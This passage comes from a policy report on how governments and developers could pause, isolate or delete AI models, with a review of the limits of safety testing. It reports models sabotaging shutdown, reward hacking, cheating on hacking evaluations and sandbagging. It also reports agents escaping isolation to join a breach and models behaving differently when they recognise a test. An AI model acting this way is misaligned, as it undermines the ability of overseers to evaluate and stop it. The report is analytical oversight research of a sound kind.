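Official inaction here has the opposite effect from inaction under the AI Kill Switch Act. If the developer requests a hearing and the Secretary never decides the case, the Secretary cannot issue a final order, and the provisional order lapses by day 45. The Secretary cannot issue another provisional order on the same facts. This protects developers against neglect, but a disorganised department could let a dangerous model return to service by missing a deadline.

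The courts give developers limited protection. A developer can challenge the constitutionality of the power at any time, but otherwise no court may review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one. If the Secretary keeps a model off for 44 days and then lifts the order, no court will review the evidence for it. A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days of the filing. The order remains in force unless the judge suspends it, and the judge can set it aside only on the usual deferential grounds, such as that it was arbitrary or contrary to law.

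In return, the bill would protect developers from some other federal restrictions. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) describes the power as the only way any federal actor may restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Under the July text, this binds even the president, and any other restriction on those grounds would be unenforceable. The clause might not prevent a repeat of the June action against Fable 5, because an official could cite another ground, such as foreign access to sensitive technology.

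Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the power to halt a model but objected that the developer still makes the first decision to release it. The developer, which profits from the release, would weigh the benefits of a risky model against the chance of catastrophe. The Secretary can correct a bad decision with an emergency order only after noticing it.

### An order from a judge

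Anthropic's draft bill requires the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge before it can stop a model. After the draft leaked, Mowshowitz collected readings of it, most of them hostile.

The AI policy lawyer Nathan Calvin gave the most specific criticism. He says the government must show an imminent risk on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act and explain in detail why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe. The judge does not defer to that explanation. The judge must also consider how a restriction would harm the developer and others, but the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm from letting the model run.

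The requirement to rule out alternatives may be the hardest to meet. A developer could propose a better classifier, tighter limits on new accounts or closer monitoring, and the government would have to show that none of these would work, even though the developer understands the model much better.

Calvin thinks the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute agrees. Their argument is strongest for state courts, because Calvin reads the draft as removing states' power to suspend a model to protect their citizens. On that reading, a state could not step in if the federal government lost its case or never brought one. Less would be lost at the federal level, where Congress has created no dedicated power to stop a model.

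Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft a "pretty reasonable AI safety bill", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency powers. He could see a case for weaker powers if one doubts that the executive branch would use them responsibly, because emergency powers are among the easiest for a president to turn against a disfavored company. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's frontier AI law in the state assembly, objected that the draft closely follows the framework Anthropic published in June and ignores what has happened since, including the Hugging Face breach.

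### Should a judge have to approve first?

Some people want officials to be able to order a shutdown before a judge approves it, because an AI agent can copy files or attack other computers in minutes and a developer with good lawyers can cause delay by contesting every technical point. Others want a judge to approve the order first because they worry that an official will make a mistake, or will use a safety power to punish a company for political reasons.

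Both camps can cite the action against Fable 5. The government acted within three days of the public release, the speed the first camp wants. But the directive was unpublished, and lawmakers from both parties demanded to know its legal basis, as Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A legal technology firm sued. The Commerce Department later withdrew the controls but reserved the right to reconsider. Anthropic argued at the time that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

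That remains the best argument for the company's draft. Critics suspect a less principled motive. The journalist Kelsey Piper concluded that Anthropic is terrified of an executive branch that can stop it at will. Mowshowitz wrote that the company seems more afraid of enforcement against itself than of a government too weak to enforce rules against everyone. They may be right, but a company that has received an unexplained order can have both a selfish reason and a good one for wanting a judge involved.

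The critics' objection to what the draft makes the government prove is stronger than their objection to involving a judge. Federal judges can already issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, and the order can last up to 14 days. If the law required only a preliminary showing of danger at that stage, a judge could stop a model almost as fast as a cabinet secretary could. The draft instead requires a detailed demonstration that no alternative would work, which is much harder to prepare overnight.

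Precedent also supports ordering a shutdown first and reviewing it afterward. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that lets federal inspectors shut down a surface mine immediately, without a prior hearing, if it poses an imminent danger to the public. The mine operator can ask for temporary relief and is entitled to an answer within five days, the same period as in Lieu's bill. The mining law also makes the inspector's order expire after 30 days unless officials hold a public hearing, but Lieu's bill has no such limit.

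In an emergency, the US attorney general can authorise surveillance of a suspected foreign agent without a judge's approval, but must apply to a special court within seven days. As a similar compromise, an AI law could let an official stop a model at once and make the order lapse after a week unless a judge extended it. Neither House bill does this. This arrangement would limit most wrongful stops to a week without delaying the stop until a hearing, although the judge would still have to decide what to do when the evidence was inconclusive.

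No way of assigning the power to stop an AI system guarantees that anyone will use it. Perez describes an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026, where riders passed a man trapped at the bottom of an escalator for more than 20 minutes. Anyone could have pressed the marked stop button, but nobody did until a transit employee arrived. An official deciding whether to stop an AI model would be less certain than those riders and would have far more to lose from a mistake.

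### What ends the stop

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent catastrophic risk that no alternative would prevent |
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| First review | Same Secretary, within five days | Hearing within the department, within 30 days | The judge decides before the stop |
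| Review by a court | D.C. Circuit, on a petition filed within 60 days | After a final order | Built in |
| If the official does nothing | Order continues | Provisional order lapses by day 45 | No stop |
| Expiry | None | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | Depends on the judge's order |
| Condition for restart | None | Order must state one | Depends on the judge's order |

Lieu's bill provides no procedure for restarting a system, although the preserved weights make a restart physically possible. Suppose the Secretary issues an order on 1 March, and the developer finds and repairs the fault by 21 March. The 48-hour window for a petition has closed. The D.C. Circuit can review whether the Secretary acted lawfully on 1 March, but the later repair has little bearing on that. The developer can still write to the Secretary, with no assurance of a restart. The Secretary could include an end date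 or conditions in the order, but the bill doesn't require this, and a later Secretary might have no interest in reopening the matter.

The FRONTIER Act handles the lifting of orders much better. Every order must state the criteria for lifting it and, if the developer could remove the danger, describe how. The Secretary must lift the order once the criteria are met or the model would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer may apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer. The July text does not specify what happens if the Secretary doesn't answer.

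A developer can get an order lifted early only by satisfying the stated criteria or convincing the Secretary that the danger is gone. The Secretary can renew a final order only after finding that the danger remains. If the evidence is inconclusive, the model therefore stays off until the order expires and then comes back on. With a provisional order followed by a single final order, that could take 135 days.

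The July text allows the Secretary to lift an order in part, which would permit a gradual return to service. Access to Anthropic's models returned in stages in June, after the company trained a classifier to block the demonstrated jailbreak. But the emergency section has no equivalent of Lieu's duty to preserve weights and telemetry. A developer under investigation could delete evidence without breaching that section, unless the Secretary had forbidden it.

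Under Anthropic's draft, the ordinary law on injunctions would apply to anything the draft doesn't address. Either side can ask a judge to modify or dissolve an injunction when the facts change, but normally has to justify the change. A developer that lost its case would therefore have to produce evidence of safety to get the injunction lifted, evidence the draft did not require before release.

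## What do pausing, isolating and destroying a model involve?

An order to shut down an AI model can mean pausing, isolating or destroying it, and each leaves different things running. This matters most for agents, because the model only produces output, such as a request to send an email. A separate program, often on another company's servers, has access to the email account and carries out the request. Perez lists six places where someone can interrupt such a system: the model, the program's connections to tools and services, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. Interrupting the system at one of these places can leave work running elsewhere, and emails that have already been sent cannot be recalled.

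| Action | What stops | Who must act | What can keep running | Rough speed | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause of inference | The model's output | Whoever runs the model's servers | The agent's program, instructions already sent, copies on other servers | Minutes | Yes |
| Pause of access | Use by some or all customers | The developer, or a company that resells access | The model, for staff and any remaining users | Minutes, if the users are easy to identify | Yes |
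| Pause of training | Further changes to the weights | The developer | Every version already in use | Minutes | Yes, from a saved copy |
| Isolation | Tools, credentials and network connections | The deployer and the services the agent uses | The model, and any connection that people overlooked | Seconds for one credential, much longer for all of them | Yes |
| Destruction | Use of the deleted copies | Everyone who holds a copy | Any copy that survives | Minutes for one file, weeks or months to find the rest | No |

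The speeds are rough estimates of the technical work, counted from the moment someone decides to act.

### Pausing

Inference means running a trained model to produce output. To stop it, the developer or its cloud provider takes the model off the servers that answer requests. If several cloud companies host the model, all of them have to act. The weights stay in storage, so restarting mostly means loading them again. If an agent uses the model, stopping inference doesn't delete the agent's program or cancel instructions it has already sent, and the program may be able to switch to another company's model.

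A pause of access is narrower, because it shuts out customers but lets the developer's staff go on using the model, for instance to test a repair. It depends on telling users apart. In June 2026 Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, although the government's directive covered only foreign nationals.

Pausing training stops the weights from changing but doesn't affect versions already in use. Developers save copies of the weights at intervals, so they can resume where they stopped or return to an earlier copy. Anthropic returned to an earlier copy in February 2026, after it found that Mythos Preview was reward hacking, or scoring well by exploiting flaws in a task instead of doing it. In April it also froze some of its training environments. It disclosed neither step until August, according to Perez, so outsiders can't assume they would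 notice whether a developer had obeyed an order to stop training.

Chip makers could also build the pause into processors. Under some proposals, a chip would stop working unless its manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed its licence. This would enforce "stop unless verified" in hardware, but someone would still have to decide what evidence justified a renewal. None of the instruments in force that Perez surveyed extends to processors.

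### Isolating

Isolation leaves the model running but cuts it off from whatever it could affect. The deployer removes the model's tools, revokes its credentials (passwords and digital keys) and closes its network connections.

In August 2026, OpenAI isolated Astra, a model in development, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability. OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security controls and moved Astra to test environments with restricted network and tool access, but development continued. Isolation suits an inconclusive result because testers can keep running the model to resolve the question, which they cannot do while inference is off.

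Isolation works only if it is complete, however. In the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another. The agents exchanged messages through a shared store of software components, which they were supposed only to read, and about 700 of them joined the attack. An engineer listing the connections to cut could easily have left out that store.

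Telling an agent to stop is not enough. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models and found that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs. Most models became more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was moved into the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above a user's. Those were staged dilemmas, and resistance was about 16% in a benchmark of more realistic situations. Even so, a deployer has little reason to depend on the agent's cooperation, because if the deployer revokes a credential, ordinary software enforces the decision whatever the model writes.

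Agents can also be too obedient. In one case Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. It did, and it also deleted its files and gave him its administrator rights. A shutdown system therefore needs to verify who sent the command.

### Reaching a safe state

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button that brings them to "a halt in a safe state", but it doesn't define a safe state. Perez uses three older technologies to examine what the term could mean.

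An escalator is an easy case for emergency shutdown. Anyone can see the danger and press the stop button, and a stationary escalator is usually safe. The main difficulty is getting people to press the button. In February 2026, an escalator near Boston trapped a man, who died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

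A chemical plant is different because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. Just cutting the power may cause the explosion or toxic release that the shutdown was supposed to prevent, so trained staff and automatic safety systems shut the plant down in a set order.

Stopping one train changes what the trains behind it can safely do. On modern British trains, a passenger alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver but does not apply the brakes, so that the train can reach a platform. This is sensible, but it confuses passengers who expect an immediate stop. When smoke filled a London Underground carriage at Holland Park in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm, saw little response, and about 13 of them climbed out onto the track.

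A safe state also has to last. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, with too few hand brakes set to hold it without the air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed, and the air pressure leaked away. The train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. Similarly, an AI agent that someone stops could be running again within minutes, because cloud systems often restart failed programs automatically.

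Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to order scans, assign beds and draft prescriptions. If its supplier turns off the model without warning, staff may not know which orders went through. A safer sequence would be:

1. The hospital stops giving the agent new cases and moves staff to a manual procedure.
2. It revokes the agent's permission to place orders but leaves its records readable.
3. Doctors and pharmacists confirm or cancel every pending order.
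4. The supplier stops inference, disables automatic restarts and preserves the logs.

These measures don't help if the hospital's staff can no longer work without the agent. Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an interruption, such as enough capacity to triage patients. He finds no such duty in the continuity rules or AI laws he examined. The AI Kill Switch Act does list switching to a backup system or an earlier version among the measures the Secretary should consider requiring. An earlier version is useful only if it doesn't have the same fault or gap in verification that led to the current one being stopped.

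A power grid leaves less time for a handover. If an AI system adjusts generators every few seconds and then stops, its last settings stay in place while demand changes, so another controller has to take over before it stops. In an existing engineering design called Simplex, a simpler and better-understood controller takes over when the advanced one misbehaves. Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, proposes a related arrangement for AI agents but has not built or tested it. An independent monitor would check each action against fixed limits, a gate would block any action outside them, a restricted or alternative controller would maintain a safe state, and a named human would have to authorise recovery.

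The grid has the same problem as the railway. If 40 utilities use the same model, one order to its developer stops all 40 systems at once. The advantage of a shutdown default over an emergency order is that everyone knows the deadline months ahead and can rehearse the handover, although utilities that expect a last-minute extension may not do so.

### Destroying a model

Destroying a model requires finding every copy of its weights. A developer may hold the version in service, backups, training snapshots, and derivatives, which are models made by training the original further. Cloud hosts, outside testers and business customers may hold other copies. Each holder has to delete its own, and if one forgets a backup, the model could be restored from it.

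The best-known American precedent is the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. In the Federal Register (2021), the FTC alleged that the company had turned on face recognition by default for most users while implying that it was off unless they chose it, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts despite promising to delete them. Everalbum had also used photos from the app to develop face recognition technology, some of which it sold to businesses under the name Paravision.

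The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 90 days to delete any model or algorithm it had developed even partly with users' biometric information. The FTC announced that its commissioners had finalised the settlement by a vote of 4–0.

The order shows that a US agency can get a company to delete a model, but it is weak support for deleting one on safety grounds. The FTC acted because of deception and unlawful data use, and made no finding that the model was dangerous. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations and gave up its right to challenge the order in court, so no judge examined whether the FTC could have forced an unwilling company to delete a model.

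The reasons for the remedy don't carry over well either. In a statement in the Federal Register, Commissioner Rohit Chopra said the order made Everalbum forfeit the fruits of its deception, whereas earlier settlements had let Google and Facebook keep technology improved with unlawfully obtained data. *Position* (2026) similarly argues that a generative AI company that deletes only the data keeps the capability it gained from them. *Real Risks of Fake Data* (2024) adds that companies which once risked a fairly small fine now risk losing a vital asset. These arguments are persuasive where a company has broken the law, but a developer whose model misses a verification deadline may have done nothing wrong and may have no ill-gotten gain to forfeit.

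The Everalbum case also shows how hard it is to verify deletion. The company had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The FTC could demand records and interview willing employees, and it agreed to publish the company's compliance report, according to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*. But as Perez points out, an outsider cannot readily confirm that no copy of a model survives, and further training can make a derivative hard to recognise. Everalbum had closed the app in August 2020, but the business continued as Paravision after the order, according to Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data*.

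### Delete or preserve?

The case for deletion is that stored weights remain a risk. A thief could steal them, a new owner could redeploy them, or a government could seize them for its own use. Someone has to guard them for as long as they exist, which may be longer than the developer stays in business.

Deleting a model deprives investigators of evidence and makes a mistaken shutdown permanent. The developer loses a model that may have cost over $100 million in computing to train, and users lose its benefits. Deletion may not remove the capability for long, since a developer that still has the training data and code can build a similar model.

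These drawbacks make destruction a poor default for unverified systems. If a check was inconclusive or late, a better or longer test may settle the question, but only if the model still exists. Even after a clear failure, the weights are evidence. Deletion makes most sense when the danger is well established, nobody can repair the model, and nobody can be trusted to guard it. The AI Kill Switch Act's duty to preserve weights and the bar on destruction in Anthropic's draft bill both fit this reasoning, though an absolute bar would prevent deletion even when all three conditions are met.

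The Everalbum order required deletion but let the company keep material that a government agency requested or that the law required as evidence. The company had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why, then delete it within 30 days after the obligation to keep it ended. An AI law could likewise order a developer to delete its working copies, keep one encrypted copy offline, and destroy that copy after the investigation and any appeal.

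Another option is unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training data from a model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) describes it as, in principle, more targeted than deleting a model and cheaper than retraining one. A developer who used it to remove a dangerous skill would still have to show that the skill was gone, and an inconclusive test could leave the model as unverified as before.

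### Published weights

None of the three actions recalls weights that a developer has published. A pause turns off the developer's own servers, isolation cuts connections that the developer or its customers control, and destruction deletes copies held by people subject to the order. Someone who has already downloaded the weights can keep running them, perhaps in another country and without supervision. California's SB 1047 reflected this limit, as its "full shutdown" covered only those derivatives that the developer controlled.

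Authorities could still make new copies harder to get. Perez writes that the EU's top court ruled in 2014 that Google had to remove certain links from searches for a person's name, even if the original page lawfully stayed online. An order to the main websites that host AI models could work similarly, although none of the instruments he surveyed is aimed at those websites. The websites could find exact copies by comparing digital fingerprints of the files, but a little further training would change a model's fingerprint.

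*On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) notes that nobody knows how the FTC would treat a company told to delete a model it had already released openly. For models with downloadable weights, a verification rule has to apply before publication, because after that a shutdown default can take effect on schedule and still leave most of the copies running.

### How often does anyone stop a harmful system?

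Perez's incident study found no stop in about 80% of 1,213 cases, which suggests that people seldom stop an AI system while it is doing harm. The cases come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by a nonprofit. Perez set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his categories and excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. He used two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, to classify the rest. They agreed on what, if anything, had stopped the system in about 80% of cases, but agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60%. Perez settled the disagreements by his own judgment and by rules he had fixed beforehand.

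His definition of a stop excludes withdrawing a system after the harm is complete. For example, the study records no stop for a Silicon Valley mall that took its security robots out of service within days after one hit a small child. The figure therefore doesn't mean that 80% of harmful systems stayed in use. The database also depends on public reports, which are unlikely to cover a stop that prevented harm.

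Among the 241 systems that were stopped, the most common cause was a private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product (76 cases). Government agencies stopped 58, courts 41, and platforms or cloud providers 34. Automatic technical cutoffs, the closest thing to a kill switch, stopped only 32.

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, a means of stopping was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but something was missing, which Perez classifies as legal authority in 506 cases and technology in 126. The split depends heavily on how he treats deepfakes and similar content. His rules count them as legal gaps, and Claude cited that convention in 331 of the 506 cases. If he had coded the disputed cases decided by this convention as technical, the legal share would have fallen from 80% to 68%.

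In 30 of the 35 agent cases where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was technology. Perez calls this breakdown exploratory, and his classification of how autonomous each system was is among the least reliable parts of the study. Of the 30 systems, 15 were vehicles, 8 were robots, 6 were software agents and one was of another type. The finding is good evidence that vehicles and robots lacked adequate means of stopping, but six incidents provide little evidence about the software agents that most of the new bills are meant to cover.

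## What can current tests establish about an AI system's safety?

Testing can show that an AI system has a dangerous ability much more easily than it can show that the ability is absent. One successful simulated cyberattack is enough to show that a model can carry one out. If a model fails a thousand times, it may lack the skill, but the testers may also have used poor prompts, supplied the wrong tools or stopped too early. The model might also have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report says a model could do this on a human's instructions or on its own.

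When a model passes a capability test, testers also need to check whether it cheated. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that all five frontier models it examined tried to cheat on its hacking tasks, in 8% to 14% of runs. A model that looks up the answer online hasn't shown that it could find the answer itself. Testers can often detect this by reading the record of the run, but they can't learn from a record of failures what a better tester might get the model to do.

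Some safety claims are bounded, meaning they concern performance on a defined task. For example, to check the claim that a triage program misranks fewer than 1% of the cases in a particular hospital's records, testers can draw a sample and count the errors. Claims that something is absent are much harder to test. One working jailbreak would refute the claim that nobody can get round the safeguards, but testers can't try every input to rule one out. The claim that a model has no hidden objective is even harder to test, because the model might behave well on every input until it had a reason not to.

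### What rules ask for and what verifiers can see

Seth and Sankarapu argue that governments increasingly ask for proof of absence while accepting evidence that can support only bounded claims. They rank a verifier's access on five levels:

1. Querying the model and reading its output.
2. Reading the developer's documentation as well.
3. Seeing part of the model's internal activity.
4. Having the full weights, training data and training process.
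5. Having a state's privileged access under its own legal authority.

The "audit gap" is the difference between the access needed to produce the evidence a rule accepts and the access independent verifiers routinely have. That routine access was estimated from voluntary agreements between developers and outside testers in 2024 and 2025.

They then assessed 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments. Green meant that verifiers could already do the necessary checks, amber that they could do so in part or with better access, and red that they would need access nobody currently provides at scale. They rated sixteen instruments amber and three red. The red ones were the EU AI Act's provisions on high-risk systems, California's current frontier AI law and the vetoed SB 1047. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit with a questionnaire, was the only one rated partly green, because most of what it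 covers is bounded. They left a UN resolution unrated.

These ratings depend heavily on the authors' judgement. California's law and the EU's rules for general-purpose models have the same access code, behaviour plus documentation, yet one is rated red and the other amber. The difference seems to come from how demanding the authors think each law's safety claims are. They checked only four of the 21 instruments against the primary text. Both authors work for a company, Lexsi Labs, so the survey does not come from a neutral public body. They acknowledge that many of these rules may deliberately require a careful process rather than proof of a result.

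Their main argument doesn't depend on the ratings. They think behavioural tests can show that a capability is present, or put bounds on bias and robustness (how well a system copes with specified variations in its input). But they think these tests aren't enough to show that a model has no hidden objective or doesn't deceive, because a model that conceals an objective throughout testing leaves the same record as a model that has none.

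This is true if a model conceals its objective perfectly, but a real model might make mistakes. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If the tests would expose such an objective 95% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If they would expose it only 30% of the time, the chance is still about 7%. Nobody knows the detection rate for a new frontier model. Researchers can estimate it by planting hidden objectives and seeing how often auditors find them, though an objective that arose by accident might be harder to find.

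### How many clean trials are enough?

Even if a system conceals nothing, ruling out rare failures takes many trials. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting operations with no complications.

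| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The first two rows are typical of safety testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put the usual test set at hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day. The last column is the failure rate multiplied by the number of queries, so it also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates it under three definitions. The strictest counts only harmful answers, and the broadest also counts gibberish.

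Running three million short automated queries is feasible. Three million agent tasks of an hour each would take about 340 years of running time, or just under two weeks on 10,000 copies, and someone would still have to judge whether each run had failed. Trials that need human volunteers, as in the earlier example of help with a biological weapon, can't be run at this scale. A single failure raises the number of trials required from 3 million to about 4.7 million.

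The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent. If testers make three million prompts by rewording 1,000 requests, and the outcome depends mostly on the underlying request, they have closer to 1,000 independent trials. In the extreme case of the model in Salako and Zhao (2022), *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, every trial repeats the result of the first, so a system with a 10% failure rate has a 90% chance of a clean record however many trials the testers run. Salako and Zhao propose including doubt about independence in the calculation, which gives a more cautious bound.

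A long run of tests without a failure may also mean only that the inputs were easy. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that a few early failures can strengthen the case that a system is reliable, because they show that the tests could detect faults.

The rule also assumes that trials resemble real use, which is probably the harder condition to meet. Users make requests that no tester thought of, and Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, accepts that some failures will appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of user requests. Attackers look for inputs that testers missed. When one of them publishes a method that works, the failure rate can rise suddenly even though the model hasn't changed.

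Test results can also depend on the scaffold, the program that manages a model's instructions and tools. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), the same scaffold raised one model to the top score on a measure of alignment and left another's score unchanged. A result for the model alone therefore can't be assumed to hold for a product built on it.

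Better statistics can help when the test data resemble real use. Jones and colleagues estimated how likely each test query was to produce a harmful answer, even if it had not yet done so, and extrapolated from the riskiest queries. When they used 900 queries to predict risks at 90,000, their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to bound the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind of failure. Testers can check the bound as often as they like and stop once it is low enough, without invalidating the guarantee. The method can also account for known differences between test tasks and real ones, but not for new approaches that attackers invent later.

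### Models that recognise tests

A test is also unrepresentative if the model can tell that it is a test. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 transcripts and asked which came from evaluations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on different transcripts, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

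These scores show that models can recognise tests when asked, but not how often they consider unprompted whether they are being tested, or whether they then behave differently. The evidence on that question is mixed.

Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, generally behaved unusually well when it recognised that it was being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved more in some cases but still behaved at least as well as its predecessors. Its good test results were therefore partly, but not wholly, due to its recognising the tests.

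OpenAI found the opposite effect in November 2026. It compared how well six models heeded warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, its programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Models succeeded in 61% of test runs when they correctly guessed the purpose, but in only 23% when they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warnings for a trick. The researchers matched test cases to real ones only roughly, but the result is evidence against assuming that models always score better when they recognise a test.

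Testers can't rely on a model to say when it has noticed that it is being tested. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 did not always say so when it recognised an evaluation. Conversely, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models that did mention a test behaved much as they otherwise would. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. That was probably the right decision, because an evaluator can't correct a score without knowing the size and direction of the distortion.

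### Safeguards under repeated attack

Safeguards have improved, but they remain breakable. Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside benchmark of resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, but it still isn't proof against every attack. Jones and colleagues found that many attempts that seem to fail have a small chance of working, so a persistent attacker may eventually succeed. Longer conversations are also a problem because a user can change the context gradually. Anthropic warned in November 2026 that refusal rates on single prompts may not show how a model behaves in real use, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

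Testers can still measure how much effort an attack takes. "Skilled attackers found nothing useful in 200 hours" is a limited claim, but it is useful if the likely attackers are less skilled or have less time.

### Safety cases and staged evidence

Safety cases are one response to the limits of any single test, because each step of the argument can rest on a different kind of evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries, where developers maintain the safety case from the start of development until they retire the system. A conventional safety case begins with a full list of hazards, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) considers infeasible for AI because some capabilities and risks are discovered only in tests that resemble deployment. It recommends narrower claims, such as ones that limit the system's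 users and tasks or compare it with an existing system.

The main advantage of a safety case is that a developer can sometimes replace an untestable claim with a testable one. For example, a bank may be unable to show that an AI agent has no hidden objective, but it may be able to show that the agent has no credentials for moving money and that a separate program blocks unauthorised payments. These controls limit the risk whatever the agent's objective, provided that the bank hasn't overlooked a connection that would let the agent move money.

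The strength of a safety case depends on its evidence. Google DeepMind argued that its models could not scheme, meaning covertly pursue goals of their own, because they lacked the situational awareness and the skill at acting undetected that scheming requires. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the company relied almost entirely on behavioural tests and never argued that such tests were enough. Anthropic used more kinds of evidence in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, including monitoring of the training process and experience with earlier models. It later raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" for newer models, citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Developers should make such revisions, but a regulator that had accepted the earlier estimate would have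 to decide whether its approval was still valid.

Limited use under close monitoring can also provide evidence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that earlier tests had missed and that staff saw during internal use of a model built for long tasks. The company turned those failures into new tests. Improving a model's results on them also made it behave more safely in actual use, which is good evidence that the tests measured something real. But limited use can't show what will happen with far more users or with determined attackers, and it exposes some people to the system before verification is complete.

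### Looking inside the model

Internal tests examine activations, the numbers a model computes while it works. The simplest tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that learns to predict something from the activations, such as whether an answer is deceptive. Seth and Sankarapu cite a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

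This is impressive, but when deception is rare, most of the answers the probe flags will be honest. If 100 answers in a million are deceptive, the probe catches at least 95 of them and also flags about 10,000 honest ones. Investigators can use it to decide which answers to examine, but not to certify that a model never deceives. The researchers also had examples of deception to train and test the probe on, whereas a verifier looking for an unknown objective may have none.

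A probe can classify accurately without measuring anything important to the model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models it studied, but *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) cautions that such separation alone has not been shown to bear on alignment. Stronger evidence comes from trying the probe on new data, and then from changing the activations, as the Sonnet 4.5 experiment did, to see whether the behaviour changes too.

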